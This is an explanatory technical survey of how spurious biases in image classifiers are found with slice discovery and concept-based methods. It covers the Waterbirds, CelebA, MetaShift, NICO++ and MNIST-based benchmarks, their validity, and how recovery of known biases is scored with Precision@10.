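# Finding spurious biases in image classifiers with concept-based explanations, and the benchmarks that test it

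## Spurious biases, error slices and concepts

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Developers train it on labeled pictures and then measure how often it labels new ones correctly. A classifier can score well on this test even if it has learned to rely on something that usually accompanies the object, such as the water behind a duck. Researchers call this reliance a spurious bias, and it causes the classifier to fail on pictures where the accompanying feature is missing.

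The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. They trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, to tell the two kinds of bird apart. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 60.0%, when random guessing would give 50%.

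Ordinary training explains much of the gap. It searches for the network parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over the training images as small as possible, where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat P}\,[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label and $\hat P$ the training set. This objective does not distinguish features of the bird from features of the background. The rule "water means waterbird, land means landbird" is correct on 95% of the 4,795 training images, so the exceptions carry little weight. Only 56 images show a waterbird on land. The average test accuracy also hides the failure, because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training set. If the worst group is the waterbirds on land, a 40% error rate there lowers the average by less than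 half a percentage point. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) derives a trade-off implying that learning a spurious correlation can even improve performance on new data that resemble the training data.

The background in Waterbirds is a spurious attribute, meaning a feature that is correlated with a class in the training data but doesn't define it. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) requires a spurious attribute to be easier to learn than the label, and most images that have it (typically at least 70% in its experiments) to carry one particular label. Images that fit the correlation, such as a waterbird on water, are called bias-aligned, and those that break it, such as a waterbird on land, are called bias-conflicting. An error slice is a group of images that share a describable attribute and on which a classifier does markedly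 worse. A classifier that relies on the background will tend to have its error slices among the bias-conflicting images.

"Spurious" has a narrower meaning in statistics, where it describes a correlation without a causal link, arising by chance or from a third factor. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed the machine learning literature and found very few papers that used a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, it failed on new data, a person would not use it, or it did social harm. A correlation can be objectionable on one of these grounds but not another. For example, an attribute that is irrelevant to the task but never fails in the available images produces no error slice, so a search for error slices will miss it. Another common description is *non-predictive*,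 which *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, uses as the basis of its definition. This can only mean non-predictive in general, since the attribute predicts the label very well within the training set.

### The slice discovery problem

Someone who already suspects the background can sort the test images by background and compare accuracies. Finding a bias is harder when nobody has recorded the attribute that matters. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes such a case, in a network that detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. The team then labelled the test images for drains and measured the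 area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect ranking of sick above healthy and 0.5 for chance. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with drains and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 had concealed the network's weakness on untreated patients, who are in most danger.

That discovery depended on an expert noticing the problem. Listing and labelling every subgroup in advance costs more and requires the expert to anticipate the subgroups. The difficulty persists in medical imaging. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes models that do well on average but fail on clinically meaningful subsets, which do not always match the metadata available to developers. This has led to interest in slice discovery methods, algorithms that return candidate error slices without first receiving the attributes that define them.

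Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, gave the problem its formal statement. Let $S^{(j)}$ equal 1 for an example that belongs to slice $j$ and 0 otherwise. A classifier $h_\theta$ has degraded performance on that slice if

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(h_\theta(X),Y)\mid S^{(j)}=1] \;<\; \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(h_\theta(X),Y)\mid S^{(j)}=0]-\epsilon$$

In this inequality $\ell$ is a performance score such as accuracy, so higher is better, and $\epsilon$ is the smallest gap that counts. Eyuboglu and colleagues used accuracy and a gap of 10 percentage points in their experiments. The problem then has these parts:

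- The inputs are a trained classifier $h_\theta$ and a labelled dataset $\mathcal{D}=\{(x_i,y_i)\}_{i=1}^n$.
- The output is a set of $\hat k$ slicing functions $\psi^{(j)}$, each of which takes an image and its label and returns 1 (in the slice) or 0 (outside it).
- The output is a success if, for every one of the $k$ true slices, at least one function picks it out with precision above a threshold $\beta$:

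$$\forall u\in[k]\;\;\exists v\in[\hat k]:\quad P\big(S^{(u)}=1 \mid \psi^{(v)}(X,Y)=1\big)>\beta$$

Precision here is the share of the images selected by a function that belong to the true slice. For Waterbirds, one function would have to select mostly waterbirds on land and another mostly landbirds on water. The functions need the label as well as the image because being on land places an image in an error slice only if its label is "waterbird".

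The criterion is lenient in two ways. A function that selects five waterbirds on land and misses all the others has perfect precision. The method may also return any number of other functions that match no true slice, so it can succeed even if a user couldn't tell which function is the right one. Researchers can apply the criterion only to datasets whose annotations identify the true slices. These slices, which are known in advance and used to check the method's output, are called ground-truth slices.

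Eyuboglu and colleagues require that the classifier underperform on a discovered slice and that the slice be coherent, meaning that its members share a concept a person would understand. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. Grouping all the misclassified images gives a slice with an error rate of 100% but possibly no common theme. Sorting the images by season gives clear themes, but the classifier may do well on all of them. Earlier methods often produced slices in which people could not find a meaningful common attribute.

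### Why a classifier fails on a slice

A coherent, underperforming slice need not come from a spurious bias. From a survey of published failures Eyuboglu and colleagues drew up three causes.

A *rare slice* is a subgroup with so few training examples that it contributes little to the average loss, so the network may never learn it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied hip X-rays in which cervical fractures made up 13% of the cases. The network detected 91.1% of these fractures, compared with 98.1% of all fractures.

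A *correlation slice* arises when the label is correlated with another variable and the network relies on that variable. It consists of the examples that break this correlation: collapsed lungs without drains and healthy lungs with them. Of the three kinds of slice, only this one amounts to a spurious bias.

A *noisy-label slice* is a subgroup whose training labels are wrong more often than elsewhere, perhaps because annotators disagreed about it or lacked the expertise. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined subgroups of limb X-rays that were labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". Only 60% of the cases with degenerative joint disease were labelled "abnormal", and the AUC for this subgroup was low, at 0.76. Rarity cannot explain the low AUC, because this was the most common subgroup they examined, at 43%.

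Real slices usually have more than one cause. Degenerative disease is also hard to see, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues counted subtle visual features as a fourth cause, which Domino's list does not include as a separate category. A network can also perform well on a rare subgroup. Limb X-rays showing metal hardware made up only 11% of the same set, but the network reached an AUC of 0.98 on them because a steel plate is easy to spot.

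The benchmarks mix causes too. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate them by splitting an image into core features $x_{core}$, which define the class, and attributes $a$, which do not:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{core}\mid y)}{P(x_{core})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{core})}{P(a\mid x_{core})}\cdot P(y)$$

When an attribute occurs more often within a class than it does overall, the middle factor is above 1 and raises the classifier's confidence in that class, which is the spurious correlation. The same factor falls when an attribute value is rare within a class, and the last factor reflects any imbalance between the classes. They find all three in Waterbirds. MetaShift, a set of indoor and outdoor cats and dogs, has only the spurious correlation, while the 60-class version of NICO++, a collection of objects in varied contexts, has other imbalances but no spurious correlation.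 The 56 waterbirds on land are therefore both bias-conflicting and rare, and an accuracy of 60% on the worst group does not by itself show whether the correlation or the rarity is responsible.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, tried to measure how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the correlation. They trained one network in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on the small groups, then computed $K$, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two networks assign to the correct labels in the worst test group. $K$ is high when the reweighted network predicts that group's labels much better. It was 2.39 for CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 0.18 for MetaShift and −0.47 for the 60-class NICO++. $K$ does not measure the correlation alone, because extra weight on small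 groups can also help a group that is merely rare. But it rose when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds, as expected. In MetaShift, the correlation is present but causes little of the difficulty.

### Biased data and biased models

A dataset has a bias when an attribute and a class occur together in it too often, and a model has that bias when its predictions depend on the attribute. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) gives an example of dataset bias from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which about 75% of leatherback sea turtles are on a beach and only 15% are underwater. These percentages don't show whether a given network uses the sand to recognise the turtle. Bell and colleagues describe a case where a model cannot have the dataset's bias. The digits in the dataset have colours that match their labels,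 but the network receives the images in greyscale, so it cannot use the colour.

Sagawa and colleagues showed how much models can differ on identical data by training the same kind of network on the same Waterbirds images with different methods. Group DRO, in the last row, minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss.

| Training on Waterbirds | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
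|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, run to convergence | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Average accuracies are within about four points of one another, while worst-group accuracy ranges from 6.7% to 86.0%. The 6.7% score is also some evidence that rarity alone doesn't explain the errors. In a two-way task, a network that had simply failed to learn a small group would be expected to guess, and so be right about half the time. This one is almost always wrong, as a network relying on the background would be.

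Examining the data can reveal biases that examining the model misses, and vice versa. A method that works from errors needs bias-conflicting images in the set it examines. As Choi and Lim note, if every test bird is over the ocean, the errors cannot reveal that a classifier relies on the ocean. Errors also understate a bias when the network has learned the relevant features alongside the irrelevant ones, or has memorised the exceptions. In Waterbirds, the ordinarily trained network classified every training image in all four groups correctly, so there were no training errors to examine. Counting attributes in the data avoids these problems but doesn't show whether any particular classifier uses those attributes.

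### Heatmaps and concepts

For years, the usual way to find out what a classifier relies on was a heatmap, which marks the regions of a single image that most influenced the output. Heatmaps have exposed real faults. Bell and Wang recount a study of pneumonia detection in which heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient in the corner of the X-ray's field of view. The token's position varies slightly between hospitals.

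A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the classifier, but a person must work out which property of that part matters. If the heatmap highlights the lake behind a duck, the classifier could be relying on the colour blue, the texture of ripples or the presence of a shoreline, and each would lead to failures on different images. The user must also decide whether the pattern holds beyond the few images inspected. Eyuboglu and colleagues argue that such inspection is slow and prone to confirmation bias.

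A concept is a property that a person can name or recognise, such as "forest background", and it is used to describe what a model responds to. Inside the model, it is a unit, a direction or a predicted value that can be compared across thousands of images. Naming a concept does not prove that the classifier uses it, though. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier slice discovery methods on this ground, because they take their explanations from a separate language-based model that has no part in the classifier's decision and may have biases of its own. It instead uses a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts and then predicts the class from those concepts alone.

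### Embeddings, CLIP, mixtures and directions

Nearly all the methods work on embeddings instead of pixels. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a network computes from an image. The numbers are the image's coordinates in a space where similar images lie close together. What counts as similar depends on the network. A bird classifier's embedding may keep the background if the classifier uses it, and may drop details that don't help with its task. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a paradox in searching such a space for failures, because training pushes networks to ignore nuisance variation, and that variation may be what causes the errors.

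CLIP is a model that embeds images and texts in one common space. Its developers, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), trained it on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying texts from the internet. Training proceeds in batches, as *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) sets out. From $N$ images and their $N$ texts one can form $N^2$ pairings, of which only $N$ are real. With four images there are 16 pairings, four right and 12 wrong. The training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the rest, where the cosine similarity of two vectors is

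$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

and equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Afterwards anyone can measure how well a phrase such as "a bird in a forest" fits a photograph. This makes CLIP useful for putting words to a group of images, but those words describe CLIP's embedding of the images, and the classifier under examination may have kept quite different information.

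To find groups in such a space, several methods fit a Gaussian mixture model. It treats the points as draws from several bell-shaped clouds, each with a centre $\mu_j$, a spread $\Sigma_j$ and a weight $\alpha_j$ that gives its share of the data. The user chooses the number of clouds, and the fitting procedure adjusts the rest until the observed points are as probable as possible. The probability that an image with embedding $h$ belongs to cloud $j$ is then

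$$P(S_j\mid x)=\frac{\alpha_j\,\mathcal{N}(h\mid\mu_j,\Sigma_j)}{\sum_n \alpha_n\,\mathcal{N}(h\mid\mu_n,\Sigma_n)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the bell curve at that point. Suppose a large cloud holds 90% of the data and has height 0.05 at some image, and a small cloud holds 10% and has height 0.30 there. The products are 0.045 and 0.030, so the image belongs to the small cloud with probability 0.4, even though it lies in a much denser part of that cloud. Because membership is a matter of degree, a method can rank the images in a slice from most to least typical and show a user only the top few.

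A concept direction is a direction in the embedding space along which one property increases. The dot product of an image's embedding with this direction gives a score for how strongly the property is present. The direction can be CLIP's embedding of a phrase, or it can come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few active units out of many. Each unit has its own direction and ideally stands for one concept. Choi and Lim obtained their sea turtle concepts this way from CLIP's embeddings, without any classifier trained on the turtles, so the directions measure what is in the pictures. Testing whether a classifier depends on the sand takes a further step, such as changing the concept and checking whether the prediction changes.

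## The known biases used as ground truth

Testing a slice discovery method requires a dataset with known error slices. Researchers have made such datasets by pasting or colouring images so that an attribute correlates with a class, or by selecting real photographs so that the two correlate. They have also used annotations of correlations already present in the data. The table summarises the datasets that recur in this literature. The datasets in its last two rows derive from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

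| Dataset and task | Spurious link | Strength in training | Ground-truth slices (training images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: landbird or waterbird | Land scene with landbird, water scene with waterbird | 95% of each class | Waterbirds on land (56), landbirds on water (184) |
| CelebA: blond or not blond | Male with not blond | 98% of men | Blond men (1,387) |
| CelebA: male or female | Blond hair and make-up with female | 94% of blond people | Blond men (1,387), women without make-up (disputable, see below) |
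| MetaShift: cat or dog | Indoors with cat, outdoors with dog | 83% of each class | Cats outdoors (150), dogs indoors (150) |
| NICO++: six classes | Each of six contexts with one class | 75, 90 or 95% of each context | 30 pairs of class and context (12 to 50 each at 90%) |
| Colored MNIST: ten digits | Each digit with a colour | 95% of each digit | Digits in a different colour |
| MNIST-Sum: sum of two digits | Red with the pair (1,1) | 90% of (1,1) pairs | (1,1) not in red (25), (2,2) in any form (25) |

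The percentages for Waterbirds, MetaShift and the digit sets give the share of a class that has the attribute, while those for CelebA and NICO++ give the share of images with the attribute that belong to the class. The two shares can differ a good deal within one dataset.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues took the birds from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, a set of annotated bird photographs, and the backgrounds from Places, a collection of scenes. The land backgrounds show forest or bamboo forest, and the water backgrounds show a lake or the ocean. Of the 3,682 landbirds in the training set, 3,498 are over land and 184 over water. Of the 1,113 waterbirds, 1,057 are over water and 56 over land. The background matches the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 images, and the other 240 make up the two ground-truth slices.

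A landbird appears in 98% of the land scenes, but a waterbird appears in only 85% of the water scenes, because landbirds are more than three times as numerous. Land is therefore the more reliable cue, and a network that relies on backgrounds should misclassify waterbirds on land more often than landbirds on water. Results from Konforti and colleagues are consistent with this. Their ordinary ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, correctly classified 75.0% of held-out waterbirds on land, 83.2% of landbirds on water, and more than 96% of each of the other two groups. Waterbirds on land are also the rarest group, which would also lower accuracy on them.

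The bird photographs in Waterbirds come with 312 yes-or-no annotations of features such as size and bill colour, which makes the dataset convenient for concept-based methods. Konforti and colleagues used 112 of them as concepts and added four for the backgrounds. They also included the indoor and outdoor attributes for MetaShift and the colour red for MNIST-Sum. In each case, the list of concepts contained the spurious attribute before the search began, an advantage that someone looking for an unknown bias would not have.

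### CelebA

CelebA consists of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Its bias occurs naturally in the data. In the usual task, the classifier decides whether a person's hair is blond, and sex is the spurious attribute. The training set has 71,629 photographs of non-blond women, 66,874 of non-blond men, 22,880 of blond women and 1,387 of blond men. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues got an average test accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

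Yenamandra and colleagues count only one ground-truth slice here, blond men, because 98% of the men are not blond and "male" therefore predicts "not blond". They count no second slice for women because most women are not blond either. However, their 70% threshold for a spurious attribute does not account for how common the label is overall. In the training set, 76% of women are not blond, so applying the threshold literally would also tie "female" to "not blond" and make the 22,880 blond women a bias-conflicting slice. Leaving them out is sensible because 85% of all training images show someone who is not blond, so women are more likely than average to be blond.

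Studies that report results on CelebA do not always train on the same images. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) removed training images until hair colour and sex had a correlation of 0.95. Their test set kept its natural imbalance, with 9,767 women who are not blond and 180 blond men. Misclassifying one more blond man lowers the accuracy on that group by over half a percentage point.

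Konforti and colleagues reversed the task, using a classifier that predicts sex and treating the other 39 attributes as concepts. Blond men remain a ground-truth slice, because 94% of the blond people in the training set are women. The paper names women with "heavy makeup" as the second slice, which is odd, because if makeup correlates with being female, the exceptions are women without it.

The accuracies in the same paper also suggest that the ground-truth slice is the exceptions, the women without heavy make-up. They are reported by lipstick rather than make-up, and one concept bottleneck model was right on 98.3% of the women wearing lipstick and 68.4% of those without. Konforti and colleagues also report a clear gap between the ground-truth slices and the remaining groups in every dataset, which holds here only if the slice is the women without make-up. The phrase "heavy makeup" is therefore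 probably a mistake. Anyone reproducing the scores would need to confirm which group was used, since following the wording would make women with heavy make-up the ground truth.

The ordinary network in this experiment barely had error slices. It was right on 95.1% of women without lipstick and 99.8% of those with it, and on 95.6% of blond men and 98.9% of other men. Neither gap reaches the 10 percentage points that Eyuboglu and colleagues required in their experiments. The concept bottleneck models had gaps of about 20 points or more on the same images. A group that the annotations mark as bias-conflicting may therefore be an error slice for one network but not another, so a fair test has to check the accuracies of the network it examines.

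### MetaShift and NICO++

MetaShift sorts real photographs by context. In the version that Konforti and colleagues used, the training set has 745 cats indoors and 150 outdoors, and 150 dogs indoors and 745 outdoors. The ordinary network correctly classified 68% of held-out cats outdoors and 76% of held-out dogs indoors, compared with about 96% for the other two groups. The two weaker groups have only 50 held-out images each, so their error rates represent 16 and 12 mistakes. The concept labels are also less certain than those for Waterbirds, because CLIP assigned all but the indoor and outdoor attributes by comparing each image with each concept's name, and any mistakes it made remain in the labels.

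NICO++ offers more slices to find. It contains photographs of objects and animals in various contexts, six of which have public annotations: rock, grass, dim lighting, outdoor, water and autumn. Yenamandra and colleagues merged the original categories into six classes and paired each with a context:

- mammals with rock
- birds with grass
- plants with dim lighting
- aircraft with outdoor
- boats and ships with water
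- land vehicles with autumn

Six classes in six contexts give 36 groups. Six are bias-aligned, and the other 30 are the ground-truth slices, five in each class. Yenamandra and colleagues made versions with correlations of 75, 90 and 95% by limiting the number of bias-conflicting images. In the 90% version, the mammal class has 2,552 images with rock and each other class has 50. The slices are small, with 12 training images of mammals in dim lighting and 24 of mammals on grass. The accuracy gap between bias-aligned and bias-conflicting groups widened as the correlation rose, so the planted correlation affects the classifier.

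The design assumes that no image has more than one spurious attribute, which Yenamandra and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. But these contexts can overlap, since a bird on the grass is usually outdoors and a lake can be photographed in autumn. A method that groups images by what they show could therefore disagree with the ground-truth labels even if a person would find its groups sensible.

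### Colored MNIST and MNIST-Sum

Coloured digits give researchers the most control. Vitry and colleagues built a version of Colored MNIST in which each digit class has its own colour, and each image receives its class's colour with probability 0.95. They also made an unbiased version, in which every combination of colour and digit is equally likely, and a version that pairs the digits with other colours. Recolouring a digit doesn't change its shape, so researchers can isolate the effect of colour on a network. Vitry and colleagues used this to estimate a direction for colour inside the network. On this dataset, they use that direction as the ground truth and test whether a discovered concept points the same way, rather than whether a discovered slice contains the right images.

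MNIST-Sum, which Konforti and colleagues introduced, places two digits from 0 to 3 side by side and asks for their sum. Of the 16 possible pairs, 14 have 250 training images each. The pair (1,1) also has 250, but 225 of those are red. The pair (2,2) has only 25 images and no special colour. The ground-truth slices are the 25 (1,1) images that are not red and the 25 (2,2) images. The (2,2) slice is a rare slice, so a method that recovers it has not found a spurious bias.

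Even the first slice is unusual, because every red image has the sum 2 and the rule "red means 2" is therefore never wrong. The failures come from images without red, where the network had few examples from which to learn that 1 and 1 make 2. Konforti and colleagues describe these (1,1) images as under-represented. Two other pairs, (0,2) and (2,0), also add up to 2, and they are never red. Both of their concept bottleneck models were wrong on every held-out image in the two slices, so the failures are easy to locate, but the test gives little evidence of how a method would handle a weaker bias.

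### Biases found in medical images

The biases above are simpler than those found in practice. For the chest-drain bias described earlier, the ground truth has two slices with opposite errors: false alarms on normal X-rays with a drain, and missed diagnoses on collapsed lungs without one. Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that drains are hard to detect in the raw image data and may not be recorded in the metadata, so someone has to label them by hand.

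Other medical benchmarks use attributes that hospitals already record. In CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays, classifiers label each image "finding" or "no finding", and the attributes are the patient's race and sex. Konforti and colleagues cite evidence that leading skin disease classifiers do worse on darker skin because the training data contain too little of it. This problem is closer to a rare slice than to a spurious correlation.

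Eyuboglu and colleagues did not rely on a handful of known cases. They generated 1,235 test settings from existing annotated data: CelebA, ImageNet, the 377,110 chest X-rays of MIMIC-CXR, and recordings of brain activity. For each setting they chose a label to predict and an attribute, then selected or altered the data to produce the kind of slice they wanted:

- For a rare slice, the chosen subgroup makes up between 1 and 10% of its class.
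- For a correlation slice, the label and the attribute have a correlation between 0.2 and 0.8.
- For a noisy-label slice, between 1 and 30% of the subgroup's labels are wrong.

With trained networks, a setting counts only if the network does in fact underperform on the chosen slice.

No answer key is guaranteed to list every coherent group on which a trained network fails. A method that finds an unlisted group has found a real error slice but gets no credit for it. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore added settings with simulated predictions, in which the errors outside the chosen slice are random. Waterbirds and CelebA have no such safeguard. On CelebA, Yenamandra and colleagues found coherent groups with lower accuracy among people who are not blond, a class for which the answer key lists no slice.

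### Why the choice of held-out images matters

A network may classify every training image correctly, so slice discovery methods usually search held-out images for errors. The difficulty of finding a bias then depends largely on how many bias-conflicting images the held-out set contains. In the official validation and test sets of Waterbirds, each kind of bird appears equally often over land and water, so half of the images conflict with the bias.

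Konforti and colleagues resampled the held-out set to match the training data. The resampled set has 819 waterbirds, 44 of them over land, so ten random waterbirds would include one over land about half the time. A high Precision@10, a common score for how many of a slice's ten most typical images are correct, is therefore much easier to get on the official sets than on this one.

Konforti and colleagues resample to find failures under the training distribution and to keep knowledge of the bias from influencing the choice of model. Someone who doesn't know that the background matters cannot balance a dataset by background. A developer who tunes a classifier on a balanced set will also tend to keep the version that relies least on the background, and so benefits indirectly from knowledge of the bias. Eyuboglu and colleagues' formal statement of the slice discovery problem also supports resampling,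 because it assumes that the training, validation and test images come from one distribution, which is not true of the official Waterbirds sets.

Resampling leaves few mistakes to work from, though. The ordinary network classified 33 of the 44 waterbirds on land correctly and got 11 wrong, while the two concept bottleneck models got 23 and 16 wrong. A method that uses only mistakes therefore has to recover this slice from between 11 and 23 images.

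According to the paper's main text, the resampled validation images come from the training set, but according to its appendix, they come from the merged official validation and test sets. The image counts support the appendix, because the training set still has all 4,795 of its images and the 3,696 validation images are additional.

Yenamandra and colleagues kept the standard splits for Waterbirds, so their scores and those of Konforti and colleagues measure different tasks. For NICO++, they fitted their method on validation images that had the same correlation as the training set, then tested it on a balanced set with 50 images for each of the 36 groups. CelebA is biased without resampling, with 182 blond men among the 19,867 images in its validation set.

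Vitry and colleagues vary the composition of the held-out set, comparing biased, unbiased and differently biased versions on Colored MNIST. For Waterbirds, they use images from the validation split and describe them as biased in the same way as the training data. This conflicts with Konforti and colleagues' description of the official split as balanced, unless the two groups started from different splits. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "Waterbirds validation set" alone how many bias-conflicting images a method had to work with.

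### Whether the benchmarks are valid

Bell and colleagues asked whether benchmarks of this kind measure what researchers use them to measure. They began with published results for 22 mitigation methods, which try to stop a classifier from relying on a bias. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. If both datasets measured resistance to spurious correlations, their rankings should have been similar.

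They proposed three criteria for a valid benchmark. One is ERM Failure, which means that a network trained by empirical risk minimisation (ordinary training) does much worse on some groups than on others. They measured this by the standard deviation of accuracy across groups. Another is Discriminative Power, which means that different methods get different worst-group accuracies. They measured this by the standard deviation of those accuracies across methods.

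The remaining criterion, Convergent Validity, requires a benchmark to agree with others that resemble it. Bell and colleagues measured agreement by correlating the methods' scores on two benchmarks. They measured resemblance by how close the two benchmarks were in $K$, their estimate of how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. For a valid benchmark, agreement should fall as the difference in $K$ grows. The Convergent Validity score measures how steeply it falls, and a score near zero means that agreement does not depend on resemblance.

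The study names eight benchmarks, six of images and two of text. The image benchmarks are Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift, the 60-class NICO++, CheXpert and ImageNetBG, in which the backgrounds are supposed to reveal the class. In CivilComments, the task is to classify whether an online comment is toxic, and the attribute is the identity group it mentions. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify how two sentences are logically related, and the attribute is the presence of negation words. The results also cover Colored MNIST.

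To test the criteria, Bell and colleagues built two datasets with the same group sizes as Waterbirds. Citybirds replaces the land and water scenes with urban and rural ones, so it should be about as valid as Waterbirds. Animals vs. Plants pairs each class with a region, Asia or Europe. A simple classifier given features from a pretrained network did no better than chance at telling the regions apart. A network can therefore hardly exploit the correlation between class and region, so the dataset should fail as a benchmark of spurious correlations.

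| Benchmark | Spread across groups (points) | Spread across methods (points) | Convergent Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
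| Animals vs. Plants | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG failed every criterion. Its groups hardly differed in accuracy, so there was no worst group for a method to improve. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants met the first two criteria but failed Convergent Validity. The controls behaved as intended, with Citybirds matching Waterbirds and Animals vs. Plants scoring near zero. Bell and colleagues attribute MultiNLI's failure to its use for a purpose its creators did not intend.

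Some of these verdicts are close. The study sets no numerical threshold, and MetaShift passed with a spread of 2.95 points across methods, while ImageNetBG failed with 2.16. MetaShift also had the lowest Convergent Validity of the benchmarks that passed. As a practical check, Bell and colleagues chose a mitigation method by its average over all the benchmarks, then over only the valid ones. The second choice did better on six of nine datasets, often by a point or two, which modestly supports dropping the failed benchmarks.

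Of these criteria, only ERM Failure applies to slice discovery, since a slice discovery method needs a network with error slices to find. The other criteria concern how a benchmark ranks mitigation methods, and the study did not rank any slice discovery methods. Waterbirds could therefore pass and still rank slice discovery methods badly. The findings about NICO++ also don't apply to the six-class version, because Yenamandra and colleagues designed a strong correlation into it that the 60-class version lacks.

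Annotation quality also matters. When Bell and colleagues randomly flipped some background labels in Waterbirds, $K$ became less able to detect the spurious correlation. Wrong labels in the ground truth would distort a slice discovery score more directly, by marking correct images as mistakes. The risk is smaller in Waterbirds, whose makers chose each background, than in CelebA, where annotators judged people's sex and hair colour from photographs.

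Bell and colleagues also object to CelebA on ethical grounds, although it meets their criteria, and say that nobody should use it for benchmarking. The benchmark links hair colour to a binary gender that an outside annotator assigned, which they consider harmful to people who do not fit those categories. Konforti and colleagues still use CelebA because, they say, there are too few standard benchmarks with known biases, but they state that they do not endorse binary gender classifiers.

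## How recovery of a known bias is scored

Scoring recovery requires a rule for comparing the slices a method returns with the ground-truth slices. Some early evaluations instead reported only the size or error rate of the discovered slices. A slice with a high error rate is not necessarily coherent, and Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, point out that it can also mislead a user about the wider group. If a classifier is right on 90% of images of zebras with people, a method that returns only the other 10% gives the impression that the classifier is always wrong on such images.

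### Precision@10

The usual score is Precision@10, which Eyuboglu and colleagues proposed and Yenamandra and colleagues wrote out for datasets with several true slices. A slice discovery method ranks images by how likely they are to belong to each discovered slice, and the score uses only the top ten. Let $S^*_i$ be a true slice and $x_{j1},\dots,x_{j10}$ the ten highest-ranked images of discovered slice $S_j$. The similarity of the two slices is the share of those ten images that belong to the true slice:

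$$P_{10}(S^*_i,S_j)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=1}^{10}\mathbb{1}[x_{jr}\in S^*_i]$$

Each of the $k$ true slices is then paired with the most similar of the $\hat k$ discovered slices, and the score is the average over the true slices:

$$\text{Precision@10}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{j\in[\hat k]}P_{10}(S^*_i,S_j)$$

Suppose a method returns three slices on Waterbirds, with these numbers of correct images in their top tens:

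| True slice | Discovered slice 1 | Discovered slice 2 | Discovered slice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Landbirds on water | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Waterbirds on land match slice 1 and landbirds on water match slice 3, so the score is (0.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.85. Slice 2 has no effect. A fourth slice could raise the score if its top ten were all landbirds on water, but no added slice could lower the score, because only the best match for each true slice counts.

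Methods that return more slices therefore have an advantage. Suppose a true slice makes up 10% of a large class. A set of ten images drawn at random from the class would score 0.10 on average, but the best of 36 such sets would average about 0.34. Yenamandra and colleagues set their method to return 36 slices per class, while Konforti and colleagues chose between 2 and 20 slices for most of the methods they compared. A score of 0.34 would be weak evidence that a method returning 36 slices had found the bias, but stronger evidence for a method returning two.

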